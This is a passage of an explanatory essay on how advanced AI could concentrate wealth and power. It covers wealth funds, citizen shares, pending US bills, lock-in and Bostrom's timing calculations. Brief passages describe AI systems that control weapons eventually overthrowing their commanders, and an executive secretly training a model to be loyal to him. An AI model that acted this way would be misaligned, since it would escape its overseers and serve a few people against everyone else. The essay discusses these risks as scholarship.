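| Public wealth fund | The state, for its citizens | The state | The companies |
| Shares for every citizen | Citizens | Citizens, if the shares carry votes | The companies |
| Shares with "kill switches" | Citizens | Citizens | The companies, but citizens can stop some machines |

A public wealth fund has an advantage over a tax because it keeps receiving dividends from the companies it owns shares in, wherever they move. Norway's fund, which holds the country's oil money, is worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government aims to spend no more than about 3% of the fund a year on average, or over $10,000 a person, on public services. Governments of both left and right have largely kept to such limits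 since 2001. But Norway built the fund while its people could vote and the state needed their work.

Alaska's oil fund has sent nearly every resident a yearly cheque since 1982, usually for between several hundred and two thousand dollars. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor vetoed about half the payment, cutting it to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. The fund itself, which residents own collectively, survived because Alaska's constitution protects its principal, and changing that would require a statewide vote.

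A wealth fund also gives more power to whoever runs the state, which is a serious drawback if the main danger is a head of government. Giving shares to every citizen avoids this, but people can sell them. In 1992 Russia gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a handful of businessmen, helped by rigged auctions, controlled much of the country's industry. A ban on sales would prevent this but could leave people with no money from their shares, since some companies, including Anthropic, don't plan to pay dividends.

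Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state shouldn't simply hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership protects other people as well as the owners, because it makes it harder for the richest to dominate everyone. And a large fund can invest and vote more cheaply than millions of small shareholders.

Anthropic's share structure weakens the arguments for public ownership that depend on control. A fund that bought every Class A share on the market would still have less than half the votes. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Unless the law required voting shares, public ownership of such companies would bring in money but little influence.

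The most radical proposal is to give citizens kill switches. Each citizen would legally own some valuable equipment and have a device that could shut it down, much as workers can now stop production by striking. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would be immensely risky if done badly. A thief or foreign power that gained control of the switches could paralyse a country. Still, this is the only proposal in the table that tries to replace the leverage people would lose when nobody needs their labour.

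Companies can also promise to share. Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020, a company commits in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Companies may agree to this early because the promise costs little when such profits seem unlikely, but someone has to enforce it later against what may be the richest company in history. Existing commitments are small compared with the problem. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Those shares are worth about $70 billion at the offer price, which is a huge sum for a charity but less than $9 for each person alive.

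Vincent and colleagues would rather increase people's bargaining power. AI companies train their models on what journalists, scientists, artists and ordinary users produce. Each person's contribution is worth little alone, and the price of information tends to fall towards zero because anyone can copy it almost for free. Vincent and colleagues want people to pool their data in organisations that negotiate over payment and permitted uses, as a trade union negotiates over wages. Governments would have to clarify that this doesn't break competition law. Such bargaining could help while companies still need fresh human work. Under HLMI, however, machines could produce most of the data too, so withholding data would eventually lose its force, as would withholding labour.

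### Why owners would agree

People often argue that owners need customers with money. Saint-Paul's *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) tests this argument with an economic model in which people buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. For each good, one owner controls the modern way to make it. In the model, AI replaces these owners' skilled staff, which saves the owners money but destroys the middle class that bought the luxuries.

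Suppose everyone then earns $100 from unskilled work. Each product sells for $10 and costs $2 to make, so the owner earns $8 per customer. The government can leave things as they are, or tax profits at 25% and share the proceeds equally:

| | No basic income | Basic income from a 25% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $100 | $125 |
| Products each person can afford | 10 | 12.5 |
| Profit per customer after tax, fifth product on the list | $8 | $6 |
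| Profit per customer after tax, twelfth product on the list | $0 | $6 |
| All owners' profit per customer | $80 | $75 |

The maker of the twelfth product wants a basic income because otherwise nobody can afford what he sells, but the maker of the fifth would only lose from one, since he would sell to everyone anyway.

The outcome depends on how owners influence policy. If one typical owner decides, as the median voter does in an election, he chooses a basic income just large enough for people to buy his product. If the state can't collect enough tax for that, he may prefer to block AI and keep the skilled jobs. If owners instead compete by paying politicians, the policy with the highest total profit wins, which is AI without a basic income ($80 rather than $75). Owners who expect voters to force heavy redistribution on them may pay to block AI instead. They may also block it if enough of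 them value staying in business for its own sake.

The model therefore gives little support to the idea that self-interest will make owners share, and it would give even less under HLMI. Saint-Paul assumes that people still earn wages from unskilled work and that the basic income adds to them. If those wages fell to zero, ordinary people could buy nothing, so owners would make no profits from selling to them and there would be nothing to tax. Owners could still trade with one another, as Drago and Laine expect.

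Uncertainty about who will win gives owners a better reason to share, provided they agree early. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows who will create the most advanced AI, and that most people value their first million dollars far more than their thousandth. Suppose ten founders each have a one-in-ten chance of ending up with $1 trillion. If they agree now to split it, each is certain of $100 billion. Once one of them has won, that founder has no reason to sign. But this only explains why the founders would share with each other. Everyone else has no chance of winning to offer in exchange, and would have to get their share through laws passed while they still have the votes and leverage to demand them.

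### What is hardest to take away

Governments can easily stop payments, or shrink them in an ordinary budget or through inflation. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right in their future Social Security benefits, so Congress can cut them. But if the government takes someone's shares, the Constitution requires it to pay compensation. Taking away the vote is harder still, because it means openly changing the rules of the whole system.

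Trammell and Ho think people can be too fatalistic about whether payments to people whose work isn't needed can last. Every developed country already supports many people whose work it hardly needs, and such arrangements can in principle sustain themselves for ever. A rich person who evades taxes faces a legal system funded by all the other taxpayers, and each of them keeps paying partly because they would face it too if they stopped. But by the same reasoning, the rich could go on making voluntary gifts for ever if each expected the others to punish anyone who stopped, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on that.

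Shares also depend on the legal system, because they are worthless if no court will enforce them. *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that once AI systems outcompete people, humanity's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving.

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti argues that property, guns, and shares in Anthropic or OpenAI won't save anyone, even billionaires, from joining that underclass. He explains why in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, where he argues that a group has a say in politics only if it can coordinate and can either use force or withhold work that others need. Jobs that survive because customers like dealing with people give workers little political power, since a strike by all the world's podcasters, for example, would change nothing. Shareholders who live on dividends have neither force nor work to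 withhold. Power would pass to the few people who give orders to the AI systems that control the weapons, and Borretti expects those systems to overthrow them eventually.

That last step assumes that alignment fails. Even without that step, the argument shows why owning shares is different from having control. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia in 2003, when the government arrested him. It then broke up his oil company, and his shares could not protect him from people who commanded the police. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) adds that people might lose control of a competitive AI economy even if they owned all its capital at the start.

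But Russia's courts were weak, and most rich people in countries with strong courts keep their property for life. Owners also share an interest in secure property, because a ruler who seizes one fortune can seize the next. The first reason Borretti gives for why he might be wrong is inertia, meaning that institutions may last because everyone with power has an incentive to keep them going. Capital is therefore likely to protect its owners as long as the people who command the machines obey the courts, and poor people's shares would have the same protection. Widespread ownership is safer than a basic income alone, but neither removes the need to control who commands the machines.

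### Bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were pending in the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
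- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models cause to outsiders without being told to. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.
- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, prescribes least and sets no binding federal safety standards.

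As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills deals directly with concentration. None would limit how much of the industry one company can control, require voting shares for the public or distribute any profits. Congress has dozens of other AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), and some may go further.

The three could still affect concentration indirectly. Evaluators inside a company might notice an executive secretly training a model to be loyal to him or her, which would be a check on who controls it. Requiring approval before release could instead increase concentration. If testing a model costs $20 million, Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, could easily pay, but a small rival may have to give up. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this problem. The version introduced in July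 scaled duties to the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

All three would also give the executive branch more power over AI companies. That helps against a company that tries to escape control, but not against a president who tries to. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for much AI legislation, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Trammell and Ho's version would give citizens control of the switches, which no major bill proposes.

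## How the two outcomes affect each other and how long each lasts

Fast progress could make concentrated power more likely because legislatures would have less time to pass laws against it. Fast progress could also make the world so rich that the powerful would lose almost nothing by sharing.

### Whether speed concentrates power

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI would worsen the "pacing problem", the tendency of digital technology to develop faster than the rules for it. Suppose a parliament needs five years to respond to a new kind of surveillance. If technology develops ten times as fast as it does now, the police will gain fifty years' worth of new tools, at today's pace, before the law takes effect.

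Small leads can also grow. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, but one is always a step ahead. If each step multiplies an economy by 2.7, the leader stays 2.7 times as large as the follower, but if growth keeps accelerating, that ratio rises. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which an economy's size after t steps is e^(t²). The leader is then about 20 times as large as the follower after the follower's first step, and about 150 times as large after its second. Cotra's argument about a leading AI company relies on a similar effect.

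Countries can also pull ahead by investing more. Suppose automated factories could double in number every two years if they only built more factories. A country that used three-quarters of its factories this way would have 269 times as many after 20 years, while one that used half would have 58 times as many. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that autocracies could keep up the higher rate because they might save more and ignore environmental rules. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country or company that seized unclaimed resources in the solar system might outgrow all others without fighting anyone.

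New weapons might arrive before good defences against them. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, so a small group might build such a force in secret. Governments would then have a good reason to watch everyone. This surveillance could expose coup plotters, but it could also help a government find its critics.

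Abundance works against the concentration of power, because sharing wealth costs its owners little when there is plenty of it. Cheap medicine and AI advisers could also reach billions of people and help them organise. But the rich could afford more machines that obey them, too.

| Effect of fast progress | Concentration becomes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Laws lag behind | More likely | Parliaments and courts don't speed up too |
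| Leaders pull away | More likely | Growth keeps accelerating and rivals can't copy the technology |
| New weapons and surveillance arrive early | More likely | Defences and legal limits come later |
| Sharing becomes cheap | Less likely | Owners want to share, or voters can make them |
| Medicine and tools reach many people | Less likely | Prices fall and nobody can cut users off |

Faster progress probably makes concentration of power more likely on balance, because laws can fall behind without anyone planning it, while sharing happens only if someone decides to share. This may not hold if countries write the most important rules before progress speeds up.

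### A head start or a permanent change

Suppose AI finds a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2040 that human researchers would have found in 2090. Millions of patients benefit in those fifty years, but after 2090 the world has the cure either way. Most benefits of faster research are head starts of this kind. The exceptions are discoveries people would never have made and those that come just in time, such as a vaccine against a disease that would have destroyed civilisation.

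Concentrated power might never end. Lock-in is a state that lasts for a very long time because nobody can change it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it slightly more broadly, as a large reduction in the range of likely long-run outcomes. This definition includes the case of a ruler who could change course but almost certainly never will.

They argue that AI with human-level abilities would make it possible to keep almost any set of goals in force for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. In the past, regimes have lost power or changed direction for several reasons that might no longer apply:

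- **Invasion.** Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. A world government would have no foreign enemies.
- **Rebellion.** Loyal machines would not turn on a ruler, as soldiers and officials have.
- **Death.** Successors often want something different. Machines don't age, and better medicine might stop rulers from ageing.
- **New technology.** The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such upheavals would end once people had invented everything important, or once a ruler banned further research.

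Longer lives alone might do little to extend a dictator's rule. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. To rule for much longer, a dictator would also need protection against rivals and rebels.

### How machines could preserve a ruler's goals

The regime would first have to record what its founder wanted. Written constitutions leave a lot open to interpretation, so the regime could instead store an AI that had learned the founder's views in detail, and consult it about each new problem. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

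Copies would protect the record from damage. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. The regime could keep copies all over the world, so that no local disaster would destroy them all.

A harder problem is that machines have to keep learning, and what they learn might change their goals. The regime could regularly restart them from the original version, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and let many copies vote on important decisions. If some idea still changed their goals, the regime could keep them away from that idea. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology, so fast progress could lead to a concentration of power that ends progress.

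The last task would be to stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to resist. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain. Watching one person day and night with these chips would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, it would cost less than $900. MacAskill thinks a ruler might not need surveillance, because the ruler could choose the preferences of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, that make up the next generation.

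The regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure itself for another 20, and then uses those 20 to gain 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

### What could still break such a regime

The argument assumes a regime with far more military and economic power than anyone else. If several strong countries remained, one could invade it or support a rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about cybersecurity, since a single successful attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. And they can't rule out that machines' goals would drift in a way nobody has thought of.

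The rulers might also change their minds. Perhaps hardly anyone would want to build a regime they could not alter later. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lock-in is feasible, and say much less about how likely it is.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson expects any power that dominated Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. That limit would hardly matter to anyone living under it. Holden Karnofsky raised a more serious doubt in 2021. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called lock-in a weak point in his series of essays on why this century may matter so much, partly because no detailed report supported the idea. *AGI and Lock-in* has since provided one, but it is still a theoretical argument about machines that don't exist. The case for a few centuries of stability, which would be bad enough,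 is much stronger than the case for trillions of years.

The same methods could protect good institutions. Machines could enforce a constitution that guaranteed free elections and allowed voters to change everything else. A country that locked in nothing would leave its democracy vulnerable to anyone who later wanted to end it.

### How long it would be worth waiting

If faster progress makes permanent mistakes more likely, people might choose to slow it down. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives the best-known argument about what would be lost through such a delay. He estimates that our region of the universe contains about 10^13 stars, and that about ten billion people could live around each. Each second of delay in settling the region therefore loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

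Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He defines existential risk as the risk of anything that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could achieve. A permanent dictatorship could qualify.

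The calculation gives potential people the same weight as living ones, but living people can't wait ten million years. About 62 million of them die each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers the question in terms of their interests. It assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, a launch raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

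People could also wait for safety research to reduce the danger. From Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time, it follows that existing people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death today, m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the danger from AI. Suppose the danger starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year. The first three rows of the table use this formula, and the last row uses the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* and assumes a future of a billion years.

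| Whose interests count | Launch when the risk is | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| People with about 10 years left | 48% | 4 months |
| People with about 40 years left | 19% | 9 years |
| People with about 60 years left | 13% | 13 years |
| Everyone who might ever live | 1 in 100 million | 170 years |

All four rows use the same facts about AI and differ only in whose lives count and how long those people can wait. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait.

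In his more detailed calculations, safety research moves fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI under present conditions "abhorrent". In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader feared that people would use its comparison of AI with risky surgery as a general argument for speed. Bostrom replied that he endorses the viewpoint of existing people only as one part of a fuller view. He also concedes in the paper that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which makes the 97% figure a poor guide to what people would choose.

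These calculations are about AI that kills everyone, but people might live long and comfortable lives under concentrated power. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a permanent regime that makes life half as good as it would otherwise be. Removing that chance would make the future 10% better on average. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year of delay, so for them the improvement would justify waiting about four years. If everyone who might live in the next billion years counts equally, it would justify waiting 100 million years.

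The people who decide when to deploy AGI may have different interests from humanity as a whole. Binder (2021) concludes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who want to survive should accept greater risks than humanity should. An ageing president or chief executive would therefore have a personal reason to hurry.

A badly designed pause could concentrate power. Bostrom points out that a national ban might exempt the armed forces, which would move AI development out of public view and make a coup easier. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a powerful authority that could later become totalitarian. He sees fewer such dangers if the leading company uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, but companies' leads are now only a few months. A longer delay would require governments to act, and probably to reach an agreement with each other.

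### Whether a few good rulers would be enough

The value of waiting also depends on how bad concentrated power would be. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines how many people should hold power if the aim is the best possible long-run future. It starts with a simplified world in which most powerful people want a pleasant life in our galaxy and don't care about the rest of space. One in 10,000 is an altruist who wants to fill that space with flourishing societies, and another one in 10,000 wants it for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. In this model, the value of the future is measured by the share of space that the altruists get.

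Ten rulers would probably include no altruist, so they would achieve only about 0.1% of the possible value on average. That average rises to about 43% with 10,000 people in power and 50% with a million, after which adding more people makes no difference. Forethought also expects people with different values to challenge one another's ideas and pool resources for things they all value a little. But a larger group is more likely to include someone who would destroy everything, which matters if one person could do so. Given these effects, the essay estimates that the best number of people in power is between 10,000 and a million.

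That range depends on guesses. Forethought's estimates of how common altruists are run from one person in four to one in a million. If a quarter of people were altruists and another quarter were their rivals, ten rulers would do about as well as a million. The calculation also leaves out fairness, so it gives no reason to exclude the other eight billion people. Forethought thinks the true best number of rulers is probably higher, for this and other reasons.

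A small group that seizes power chooses itself, so the public can't select its members for kindness or wisdom. MacAskill expects people who become dictators to be unusually likely to have traits such as sadism, narcissism and psychopathy. Even a well-meaning ruler might hear only from flatterers and from machines that agree with everything. Members of a small group would also tend to think alike, whereas Forethought's calculation assumes that they differ as much as people picked at random. If the public could choose rulers well, a few kind and wise ones might do better than a large, quarrelling group, because they could agree quickly and there would be fewer people to worry about.

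Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is more important than preventing more diffuse concentrations of power, such as growing inequality of wealth. A world run by its ten million richest people would be deeply unfair, but those people would probably include many with good values and the means to act on them, while a group of ten who had seized power together might include none.
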